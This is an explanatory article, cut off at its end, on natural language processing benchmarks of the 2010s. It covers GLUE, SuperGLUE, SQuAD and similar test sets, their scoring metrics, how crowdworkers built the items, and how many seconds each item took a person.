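# Natural language processing benchmarks of the 2010s and how long their tasks took people

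## What was a language-processing benchmark in the 2010s?

Natural language processing is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including translating it, sorting it, and answering questions about it. During the 2010s, researchers in the field measured their progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. An item is a single scored question or example. The items of that decade were small. One might be a sentence from a film review with the question of whether the reviewer liked the film. Another might be a Wikipedia paragraph with a question whose answer appeared in the paragraph. People needed seconds for most items and about a minute for the longer ones. People disagree about how much a high score on such items shows about a system's ability to do work that takes people hours or days.

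### The parts of a benchmark

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up the practice as splitting the data in two, letting people do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their systems on the test set. Every item pairs an input (the film-review sentence) with a correct answer ("positive"), which researchers usually call a label. The labels together make up the answer key. The people who build a system train it on the labeled examples in the training set, compare variants of it on a smaller development set, and then report the score on the test set, which should be new to the system.

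The data is split because a program can do well on examples it has stored. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and tested a fairly simple statistical model on it. The model scored 91.7% on the questions it had trained on and 51.0% on the development set. They divided the dataset by article rather than by question, so that no article had questions on both sides of the split.

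Some organisers kept the test labels private. GLUE, a suite of nine tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues presented in *GLUE* (2018), had private test labels for several of its datasets. A team ran its system on the test inputs and uploaded the outputs to a website, which returned a score for each task. The website also had a leaderboard, a public table that ranked systems by their average score over the nine tasks.

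*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions under which such a score is a fair estimate of how the system would do on further items from the same pool: the test items played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from that pool, and there are enough of them. A broader claim, such as "this system can read", requires further assumptions, for instance that the items are a good sample of what reading involves, and the score is no evidence for those assumptions.

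Most leaderboards also listed a human baseline, the score that people get on the benchmark, which depends a good deal on who is tested and how their answers are scored. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to every test question, treated the second as the human attempt, and graded it against the others. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced the dataset's second version, used a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question and said the earlier method had probably underestimated human accuracy. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, and described the result as a conservative estimate in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). "Human performance" on a leaderboard of this period therefore often meant the score of lightly trained people working quickly, rather than the best a careful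 expert could do.

### Accuracy, exact match and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. A system that labels 100 review sentences and matches the answer key on 90 of them has an accuracy of 90%. Accuracy is enough when there are only two or three possible answers. When a system has to mark a stretch of words in a text, its answer can be nearly right, so SQuAD used two measures.

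Suppose the answer key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system marks "monsoon trough". (Rajpurkar and colleagues give this pair as a typical disagreement between people.) Exact match gives credit only for the identical phrase, so the system gets 0. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The scoring rule ignores articles and punctuation, which leaves four words in the key and two in the system's answer, and both of those two also occur in the key. Two fractions follow:

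- Precision, the share of the system's words that are in the key: 2 ÷ 2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the key's words that the system found: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If the key lists several acceptable answers, the best match counts. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions. On SQuAD's test set, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most of the mismatches came from minor differences, as in the monsoon example.

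F1 is also used in labelling tasks where one label is much more common than the other. One of the GLUE tasks is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in 63% of the pairs they do not. On data with that balance, a program that always answered "different" would have an accuracy of 63%. Its F1 would be zero, because recall here is the share of true matches that the program finds, and it would find none.

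### Who wrote the items

Much of this material came from crowdworkers, people whom researchers paid online, usually per small task, to write or label items. The best-known marketplace for this work was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in late 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. At one point, more than 500,000 workers had signed up, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, adds that the work typically paid too little.

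Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, describe how Amazon Mechanical Turk works. A requester posts a batch of short forms, sets a price for each form and decides how many people should fill it in. The requester can exclude workers who failed a short test or whose earlier work other requesters rejected too often. Workers choose which forms to fill in, the requester approves the results, and Amazon passes on the money.

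Snow and colleagues tested whether untrained people could produce usable labels. They took five tasks that experts had already labelled and collected ten new labels per item from Mechanical Turk, paying $25.82 for 21,690 labels. When workers rated the emotions in a newspaper headline, the average of four workers agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert did. When workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used, their majority answer differed from the answer key on only one of 177 examples, and that was an error in the key. However, the researchers had chosen tasks that they expected laypeople to learn easily, and they accepted only multiple-choice or numerical answers.

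In the 2010s crowdworkers also wrote the items. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 2,500 workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", the true one could be "There are animals outdoors." Each original caption yielded three sentence pairs that were already labelled.

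Bowman and colleagues then had about a tenth of the pairs checked by four more workers each. A label counted as the correct answer if at least three of the five people involved had chosen it, and about 2% of the pairs ended up with no label. After catching some workers guessing at random in an early batch, the researchers restricted the checking to about 30 people they trusted.

### From shared tasks to suites

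Language-processing benchmarks predate the 2010s. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers, and the senior ones remembered a small field in which people judged each other's toy demonstrations by eye. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had funded much of this work without asking for measurable results. In the late 1980s it switched to common datasets with held-out test data. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, followed in 1993, and researchers began competing to raise their scores on it. The interviewees still disagreed about the change. Some missed the funding for odd ideas that did not score well at first, while others thought that comparing numbers had brought people together and rid the field of elegant methods that did not work.

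By 2010, the usual benchmark was a yearly shared task, in which organisers published a problem and some data, teams submitted systems, and the organisers scored them all in the same way. The Conference on Natural Language Learning had run one every year since 1999, according to *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015). SemEval, an annual workshop with many such tasks, was larger. In *What is SemEval evaluating?*, Wysocki, Florea and Freitas (2020) counted 96 tasks between 2012 and 2019, and F1 was the most common metric. The number of teams rose from 62 to 646, and in 2019 about 84% of them entered tasks in sentiment analysis, where a system typically labels a short text as positive or negative. Few teams entered tasks with more elaborate outputs, such as a program or a timeline.

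Around 2015 the datasets became much larger. The yearly challenges in natural language inference had each offered fewer than a thousand examples, while Bowman and colleagues' 2015 dataset had 570,152 sentence pairs. SQuAD, released in 2016, had 107,785 questions, compared with 2,640 in an earlier crowdsourced reading test. Both groups wanted enough examples to train neural networks and other models that need a lot of data.

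Benchmark suites began to appear in 2018. GLUE combined nine existing datasets under one average score and was meant to reward systems that could handle more than one kind of problem. In October of that year, Google introduced a language model called BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first pretrained the model on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each benchmark task by adding one output layer and training the whole model further on that task's own examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised machines. So the BERT that answered questions about Wikipedia and the BERT that labelled film reviews were separate models, each trained on thousands of examples of exactly the kind of item in its test.

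### Length, difficulty and size

Human completion time is how long a suitable person needs to read and answer one item, or to finish one task. Researchers in the 2010s seldom treated it as worth reporting, though it later became a way to measure AI systems. It is easy to confuse with dataset size and item difficulty.

A benchmark of 100,000 short items is still a test of short tasks. Workers who answered SQuAD's questions were advised to do five in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. At that pace, one person would need about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, to answer all 107,785 questions. That doesn't make SQuAD an 18-week task, because no question depends on the answer to an earlier one. A mistake affects only one item, and a thousand people could divide them up and finish within an hour.

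A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another, and the worker must keep track of the current state and recover from errors. Moving a company's records to a new database is an example. A careless decision on Monday about how to store dates can spoil Thursday's work, and someone has to notice the problem and trace it back to that decision.

A large number of items provides training material and makes scores more precise. If a system would get 80% of items right in the long run, its score on the smallest test set in GLUE, which has 146 items, would typically be about 3 percentage points too high or too low by chance. On the largest of the natural language inference sets, which has 20,000 items, the error would be about 0.3 points. The added precision helps when comparing systems with similar scores, but having more items does not make each item longer.

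Difficulty varies a great deal among items of similar length. The statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried on SQuAD had an F1 of 72.1% when the answer was a date and 34.3% when it was a clause. People also did worse on clauses, but by less, scoring 84.5% against 93.9% on dates. The model's score also fell as the grammar of the question diverged from that of the sentence containing the answer, while people's scores did not visibly change. Difficulty therefore depends on who or what is answering. A long job can also be easy. Copying ten thousand addresses from paper forms would keep a clerk busy for weeks, but no step would be hard. It is not a long-horizon task either, because no form depends on another.

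## What did the benchmarks ask a system to do?

An item could be as small as one word in a sentence or as large as a news article with a question about it. The permitted answers varied much less, and the system almost always had to pick a label from a short list, give a number, or copy words from the given text.

### Labelling words

In part-of-speech tagging, a system takes a sentence and assigns each word a grammatical tag. The data usually came from the Penn Treebank, which has more than 4.5 million words of American English. CST's *The Penn Treebank Tag Set* lists the permitted tags, such as CC for a coordinating conjunction ("and") and DT for a determiner ("the"). Covington Innovations reproduces a tagged file containing "They/PRP have/VB also/RB led/VBN", where the tags mark a pronoun, a verb, an adverb and a past participle. The metric is accuracy, the share of words with the right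 tag.

In named entity recognition, a system finds the names in a text and labels the kind of thing each one refers to. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) described a dataset of Reuters news stories that researchers kept using throughout the 2010s. It has four categories: people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous group for words like "Italian". Given "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a system should mark "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a place, and leave the other words unmarked. The English test set has 3,684 sentences containing 5,648 names.

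Because most words are not part of any name, the organisers used F1 instead of accuracy. They calculated it over whole names, counting a name as correct only if the system found its exact boundaries and its category. Suppose a system marks "U.N. official" as the organisation and gets the other two names right. Two of its three names are correct, and it has found two of the three in the key, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Unlike this measure, SQuAD's F1 would have given some credit for "U.N."

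Word-in-Context, or WiC (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018), tests whether a system can tell a word's meanings apart. The system reads two short texts that share a noun or a verb and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. "Bed" has different meanings in the bed of a river and the bed someone sleeps in, so the answer is false. "Window" has the same meaning in a two-hour window of clear weather and a window of time in which to catch some thieves, so the answer is true. Systems are scored on accuracy over a test set of 1,400 pairs, half of them true.

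The pairs came from example sentences in dictionaries, and a pair was labeled true if the dictionary listed both sentences under the same sense. The main source was WordNet, a database of English words with very fine distinctions between senses, including more than 40 senses for the verb "run". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose senses were closely related.

A true-or-false question about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences does not specify how fine a distinction to draw. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, give the example of "club". If one sentence is about a social club and the other about a decision-making body, the word means "an organised group" in both, yet a careful reader could still call the meanings different. They tested six older open models on new pairs built in the style of WiC. Average accuracy rose from 67.7%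 to 71.9% when the models also got a list of the word's possible senses, though Zhou and colleagues point out that the list may also have helped by providing information about the word. But when people reviewed the models' errors, they found that many were disagreements about where one sense ends and the next begins.

### Judging one sentence

In sentiment analysis, a system assigns one label to a whole sentence. The best-known dataset of the decade, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. One of them is "This film doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor", and the correct label is negative. A program that counted pleasant words would get it wrong because it would count "cleverness", "wit" and "intelligent" as positive and ignore "doesn't care about".

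Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built the dataset with such sentences in mind (*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, 2013). A program split every sentence into its grammatical phrases, 215,154 in all. Three Mechanical Turk workers then rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence them.

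The SST-2 version has only two labels, positive and negative, and its metric is accuracy. It leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and its test set has 1,821 items. The choice of labels greatly affects the score. The best model that Socher and colleagues tried classified 85.4% of sentences correctly as positive or negative, but 45.7% correctly when there were five grades of sentiment and the neutral sentences were included.

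In the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a system must judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. For example, "They can sing" is acceptable, and "many evidence was provided" is not. For *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics textbooks and papers, whose authors had already marked them as good or bad. They left out sentences that break only rules taught in school, such as the rule against ending with a preposition. Nangia and Bowman later gave the task to crowdworkers, instructing them to work out whether the speaker of each sentence was a native speaker of English.

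About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, and with that balance F1 is no better a guide than accuracy. A program that always answered "acceptable" would have an F1 of 0.82, because F1 here measures how well a program finds acceptable sentences and this program finds all of them. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation coefficient instead, which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

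TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the system labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it labels acceptable, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it labels unacceptable. If 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, and a system correctly labels 60 of those and 20 of the other 30, its accuracy is 80% and its coefficient is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.52. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A program that always answers "acceptable" scores 0 by convention. CoLA's test set has 1,063 sentences, about half of them from publications that supplied no training examples.

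### Comparing two sentences

In a paraphrase task, the system decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The pairs in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, or MRPC, come from online news. In one pair, both sentences state that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of distorting his evidence, but the clauses are in a different order. The correct answer is yes. The test set has about 1,700 pairs, while the one for Quora Question Pairs, or QQP, has 391,000. Both tasks are scored by accuracy and F1.

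It isn't always clear what "the same" means in QQP. In the 25 labeled pairs that Nangia and Bowman print, questions about preparing for a job interview and preparing for a first job interview count as the same, while questions about charging a 10,000 mAh power bank and charging a 13,000 mAh one count as different. They could not find a short set of instructions that matched the labels. They suspected that this hindered their crowdworkers, who saw only 20 examples, more than it did models trained on 364,000.

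In the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), a system gives each pair of sentences a number for how similar they are in meaning. Human raters gave "A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off" a 5, the top of the scale. The pairs come from headlines, captions and inference datasets, and the test set has about 1,400 of them. The score consists of two correlations between the system's numbers and the human ratings. Pearson's measures how close their relation is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how well they agree on the order of the pairs.

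In natural language inference, researchers call the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis. A pair that Wang and colleagues wrote to diagnose systems' errors shows why the order matters:

- I have never seen a hummingbird.
- I have never seen a hummingbird not flying.

The second sentence follows from the first, because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one at rest. The reverse does not hold, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds only in flight.

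SNLI, the 2015 dataset of photograph captions, contains 570,000 pairs. Its three labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral. For example, a caption about dogs in a field entails one about animals outdoors. MultiNLI uses the same labels but draws its premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, transcribed speech and government reports. In one pair, the premise that people began to line up for a White House tour at the other end of Pennsylvania Avenue entails that people formed a line there. About half of the 20,000 test pairs come from kinds of text that also appear in the training set, and the other half come from kinds that do not. Systems get a separate accuracy score for each half.

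Recognizing Textual Entailment, or RTE, combines data from several yearly challenges and has only two labels, entailment and not entailment. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE, gives an example. The premise is that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Many readers would have known that he did, in 1995, but the premise doesn't include this, so the correct label is "not entailment". The test set has about 3,000 pairs, and the metric is accuracy.

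### Working out a pronoun

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, with a pronoun that changes its reference as a result. A well-known pair goes like this:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" refers to the trophy, and in the second it refers to the suitcase. To work this out, a reader has to know that an object fits inside a container only if the object is smaller. The grammar doesn't help because it is identical in both sentences. Knowing which words tend to occur together doesn't help either, because trophies and suitcases can both be big or small.

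The original task was to choose the right noun from a list. Wang and colleagues turned it into an inference task for GLUE by replacing the pronoun with each candidate. With the first trophy sentence as the premise, "The trophy is too big" would be one hypothesis and "The suitcase is too big" another. The two are separate items, so a system could accept both and get one right. This version, called WNLI, has 634 training items and 146 test items, and the metric is accuracy.

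Some premises in WNLI's training set also appeared, by accident, in the development set with the other candidate and therefore the opposite label. A system that memorised the training set would get those items wrong and could score far below chance. SuperGLUE has a version without this overlap, called WSC. The system sees a text with one pronoun and one noun marked and says whether they refer to the same thing. In one item, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, which Pete put in his book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." With "Pete" and "He" marked, the answer is false.

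### Completing a text

In LAMBADA, a system has to supply the missing last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, two people talk about a pregnancy that had frightened them both. The last sentence is "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?", and the missing word is "miscarriage". LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word human readers could guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The development and test sets together contain 10,022 passages, and the metric is accuracy. Unusually for the period, the system may answer with any word, though only the original one counts as correct.

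Most completion tasks were multiple choice. In the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA, the system reads a sentence and picks the more plausible of two causes or two effects. For example, it must choose whether "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut" is the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass". COPA has 1,000 items, all written by hand, and half of them form the test set.

SWAG has about 113,000 items, each with the start of a scene and four possible endings, from which the system picks the right one. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one of the wrong ones puts her in the crowd, watching the dancers. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that other models had trouble telling from real ones. HellaSwag, with about 70,000 items, used the same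 method with stronger models. In one of its scenes, a woman is with a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, and the right ending is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". COPA, SWAG and HellaSwag are all scored by accuracy.

A system can answer a multiple-choice item by scoring each choice separately. For COPA, Wang and colleagues joined the given sentence to each alternative, used BERT to score each combination, and chose the alternative with the higher score.

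### Answering questions about a passage

The longest of the common items included a passage of a paragraph or more. In SQuAD, for example, the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" comes with a paragraph saying that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity". The answer has to be a span, a stretch of consecutive words from the paragraph. Spans are easy to score and allow far more possible answers than a multiple-choice test does. A paragraph of 100 words has 5,050 spans, since the answer can start at any word and end at that word or any later one.

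To find the answer, a system often had to match the question to a sentence that was worded differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand. In 64.1% of them, the grammar of the question differed from that of the sentence with the answer, and in 33.3% the main difference was a synonym, such as "called" for "referred to". Only 13.6% required combining information from more than one sentence.

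In the first version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph. A system could simply pick the span that seemed most closely related to the question, without checking that it was an answer. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that their paragraphs don't answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system that doesn't check will give the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the treaty's name. Leaving an unanswerable question blank scores 1, and any other response scores 0. Almost half of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, so a system that left every question blank would score 48.9%, according to *Know What You Don't Know*. The other questions are still scored by exact match and F1.

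BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each with a paragraph from Wikipedia. One question is "is barq's root beer a pepsi product", and the answer is no because, according to the paragraph, the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. The people who asked the questions had not seen the paragraphs, unlike SQuAD's workers, who wrote questions about a paragraph in front of them. The test set has 3,245 questions, and the metric is accuracy.

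In MultiRC, a question can have several correct answers, and the system marks each candidate as true or false. In one story, a girl called Susan has a sick friend who is not expected at her birthday party, but all five friends show up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and three of the five candidates are true: "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". The story doesn't state that she recovered, so the system has to infer this from her illness and her arrival.

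MultiRC's test set has 166 questions with 1,800 candidate answers, and systems are scored on two metrics. F1 is calculated over all the candidate answers together, while exact match gives credit for a question only if the system marks every candidate correctly as true or false. If the test had a single question with three correct answers, and a system marked two of them and nothing else as true, its precision would be 1 and its recall 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8, but its exact match would be 0.

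ReCoRD gives the system a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail and a sentence with a name missing, and the system fills the gap with a name from the article. In one example, the article reports that Puerto Rico voted to become a US state. The sentence is about people who can say they never voted for the winner when they discuss "the ___ presidency", and the answer is "US". Any form of the name that occurs in the article counts as correct. The test set has about 10,000 items, scored by F1 and exact match.

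RACE comes from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. It has almost 28,000 passages and almost 100,000 questions with four options each. Systems are scored on accuracy. In one passage, a girl in an English village hands a letter back to the mailman, and the system has to choose the reason, which is that she already knew what the letter said. The answers don't have to be spans of text from the passage, so the questions can be about motives or the point of a whole passage.

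### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Eight of GLUE's nine datasets appear above, and the ninth, QNLI, is a simplified form of SQuAD. Wang and colleagues split each SQuAD paragraph into sentences and paired each one with the question, so the system only has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. This kept every item in GLUE to one or two sentences.

If a task has two metrics, the overall GLUE average uses their mean. The table shows the calculation for the best baseline system that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018, with all values multiplied by 100.

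| Task | What the system decides | Metric | Test items | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable? | Matthews correlation | 1,063 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | Accuracy | 1,821 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 1,700 | 81.2 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 391,000 | 73.7 |
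| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | Two correlations | 1,400 | 73.3 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | Accuracy on two test sets | 20,000 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 5,400 | 79.8 |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow? | Accuracy | 3,000 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence with the noun filled in follow? | Accuracy | 146 | 65.1 |
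| **GLUE score** | | | | **70.0** |

The GLUE score averages results in different units. The 33.6 on CoLA is a correlation, and a system that had learned nothing would get about 0. The 65.1 on WNLI is an accuracy, and it is the score a program gets by always answering "not entailment". No baseline beat that, so about 7 of the 70 points in the total come from a task the system could not do. The tasks also have equal weight regardless of size, so one WNLI item counts for about 0.08 points of the GLUE score, roughly 2,700 times as much as one pair of Quora questions.

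SuperGLUE, released in 2019, has eight tasks. It kept RTE and the Winograd sentences, the two hardest tasks in GLUE, and added WiC, COPA, BoolQ, MultiRC, ReCoRD and CommitmentBank (CB). CB is a small inference set about what speakers commit themselves to. In one item, a speaker asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?", and the hypothesis is "they are setting a trend." The answer is "unknown", since asking a question doesn't commit the speaker to either answer. Three tasks (BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD) come with passages, so their inputs are longer than anything in GLUE.

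The scoring stayed the same. Wang and colleagues said they had no fair way to decide which tasks should count for more, so they weighted them equally. The 250 test items in CommitmentBank therefore counted as much as the 10,000 in ReCoRD. Only ReCoRD had more than 10,000 training examples. Teams could submit results at most twice a day and six times a month, which made it harder to tune a system to the hidden answers by trial and error.

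### What the formats have in common

Each item contains all the text the system needs, though some items also call for general knowledge, such as how trophies fit into suitcases. The system never has to find another document or ask anyone for a missing detail. In SQuAD 2.0, the paragraph sometimes lacks the answer, and the system should then leave the question blank, whereas a person at work would more likely look it up.

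**The system reads each input and answers once.** A part-of-speech tagger produces many tags, but it gets the whole sentence at the start. Most translation tests also provide the whole input at the start, though the system responds with a text it writes itself. The score doesn't depend on how the system reached its answer or whether it could have noticed and corrected a mistake.

The test items were independent of one another, even when several SQuAD questions shared a paragraph. Under SuperGLUE's rules, systems that shared information between test items were not eligible for its leaderboard.

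**Nothing a system did changed the input it received next.** The test items were fixed before it ran. This was true even of the standard test for QuAC, a 2018 dataset of conversations in which later questions refer back to earlier ones. A system that got the first question wrong still received the correct answer as part of the input for the second.

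## How long did one item take a person?

Most items of a sentence or two took people roughly 10 to 30 seconds. A question about a paragraph took about 25 to 90 seconds, depending largely on whether the person had already read the paragraph for an earlier question. A minority of benchmarks required much more, such as an answer about a whole book or a 20-minute conversation.

These figures are rough because few research groups timed the people who labelled their data, and those that did mostly timed a whole session, which gives only an average time per item. Some groups published the pace they recommended to workers. Others published what they paid for each label, which gives a time if one also knows what the workers earned per hour. For film-review sentences and many other short items, the time has to be estimated mainly from the length of the text.

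### Measured times

The best timings are for Winograd schemas, the sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tested questions for a contest between computer programs on 21 people, most of them computer science students at New York University. One test had 108 pronoun questions adapted from literary texts. Two others each had 89 Winograd sentences that the researchers had written. The participants read the questions on paper and wrote the letter of the noun that the pronoun referred to, or an X if they thought the sentence was truly ambiguous.

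Sixteen people each completed the literary test and one of the others, 197 questions in all. One of them finished in 25 minutes, or 7.6 seconds per question. The rest took 45 to 75 minutes, or 14 to 23 seconds per question. The remaining five participants completed only one test in the same 45 to 75 minutes, so they averaged at least 25 seconds per question. Three of those five were native English speakers, compared with a third of the whole group, so trouble with the language probably doesn't explain their slower pace. They may just have been careful. Nobody timed the participants individually, and the averages include any pauses and the time three people spent asking what a word meant.

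David Bender had run a similar experiment in 2015 with 403 Mechanical Turk workers, who answered 40 questions each. They averaged 15 seconds per question, according to Davis and colleagues. In both experiments, people gave the intended answer slightly more than 90% of the time. Students working on paper and crowdworkers working on screens took about the same time, so 15 to 20 seconds per question is probably the most reliable estimate for any benchmark of the decade.

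An average of this kind covers both easy and hard items. In *A German WSC dataset comparing coreference resolution by humans and machines* (Petersen and Spalek, 2025), 100 German speakers each completed 25 sentences online: ten Winograd sentences and 15 fillers. They chose one of three pronouns to fill a gap, then rated their confidence. A session lasted 10 to 15 minutes, or 24 to 36 seconds per sentence including the rating. People were right in 65% of the slowest tenth of responses and 71% of the fastest tenth, so a slow response was more often a sign of difficulty than of care that improved accuracy. The ten people who saw each Winograd sentence all chose the same pronoun for only 28 of the 100 sentences.

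Davis and colleagues used their 2016 results to pick the questions for the contest, mostly keeping those that nearly everyone had answered as intended. If people answer easy questions faster in English too, they would have needed somewhat less than 18 seconds for the questions that the programs faced.

Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who built the Penn Treebank, timed annotators tagging words at the start of the project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics practised for 21 hours. Each then tagged four 2,000-word texts from scratch and corrected a tagging program's output on four others. Tagging from scratch took an average of 44 minutes per 1,000 words, or 2.6 seconds per word, and correcting took 20 minutes, or 1.2 seconds per word. At those rates, a 25-word sentence would take 66 seconds to tag and 30 seconds to correct.

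The annotators also made fewer mistakes when correcting (4.0% of tags, against 5.4%), and the project produced its answer key that way. But the systems later tested on the Penn Treebank started from bare text, so the comparable human time is 66 seconds. Marking the grammatical structure of a sentence was slower still. After three or four months of practice, annotators corrected a parsing program's output at roughly 750 to 1,000 words an hour, or 90 seconds to two minutes for a 25-word sentence. A person reads such a sentence in about six seconds and spends the rest of the time making decisions, since every word needs its own tag.

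Some published times show how long a whole batch took to finish, not how long a person spent on one item. Snow and colleagues give a number of hours for each of their five labelling tasks, counted from when they posted a batch to when the last worker submitted. They collected 8,000 inference labels in 89.3 hours. That works out to 40 seconds per label, but it doesn't show how long a person spent on each one, because at any moment several people might have been working on the batch, or nobody. Only one of their tasks allows a firm conclusion about time per item. Ten workers rated the similarity of 30 pairs of words, such as "boy" and "lad", and all ten had finished within 11 minutes of the posting, so none of them can have taken more than an average of 22 seconds per pair. That limit includes the time to find the task and read the instructions, so the true figure is probably far lower.

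### The pace that SQuAD recommended

SQuAD has recommended times but no measured ones. After one worker had written the questions about an article, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked other workers to answer those in the development and test sets. These workers saw the article's paragraphs and the questions, but not the original answers. They highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each question, or submitted the question without marking anything if they found no answer. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one worker marked nothing. The recommended pace was 24 seconds per question, so their pay of $9 an hour came to 6 cents per answer.

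Workers answered the questions for a whole article at a time. An article in the test set has 207 questions on average, so it took almost an hour and a half at the recommended pace. Writing the questions took longer than answering them. The researchers asked workers to write up to five questions per paragraph, with answers, in four minutes, which allows 48 seconds for each if they wrote all five.

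For the second version of the dataset, *Know What You Don't Know* recommends spending one minute per question, two and a half times as long as for the first version. Workers saw each paragraph with all of its questions, answerable and unanswerable shuffled together, and either highlighted an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. At a minute each, the questions about one article in the test set would have taken a worker more than five hours.

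It makes sense that unanswerable questions take longer, since someone who finds the answer can stop reading, while someone who doesn't has to check the rest of the paragraph before giving up. The question writers also made sure that each paragraph contained something that looked like an answer, which takes a second look to rule out. When people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the false answer its writer had identified.

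Unanswerable questions cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure of the first version, in which every question was supposed to have an answer. They collected new questions about Wikipedia articles, newspaper stories, Reddit posts and product reviews. They write that they kept the original time per task, but they did so only for writing questions. They asked workers to spend one minute answering each question, instead of the original 24 seconds. The instructions and interface were otherwise almost the same.

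The two recommended times for the same kind of item differ by a factor of two and a half. Researchers chose both as reasonable times, and a worker could go faster or slower, so the 24 seconds should not be read as a measurement. Still, the two recommendations are of the same order of magnitude, since neither group expected a question to take five seconds or five minutes.

### Working back from pay

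If researchers report both the payment per label and the workers' hourly earnings, the time follows:

seconds per label = payment per label ÷ hourly earnings × 3,600

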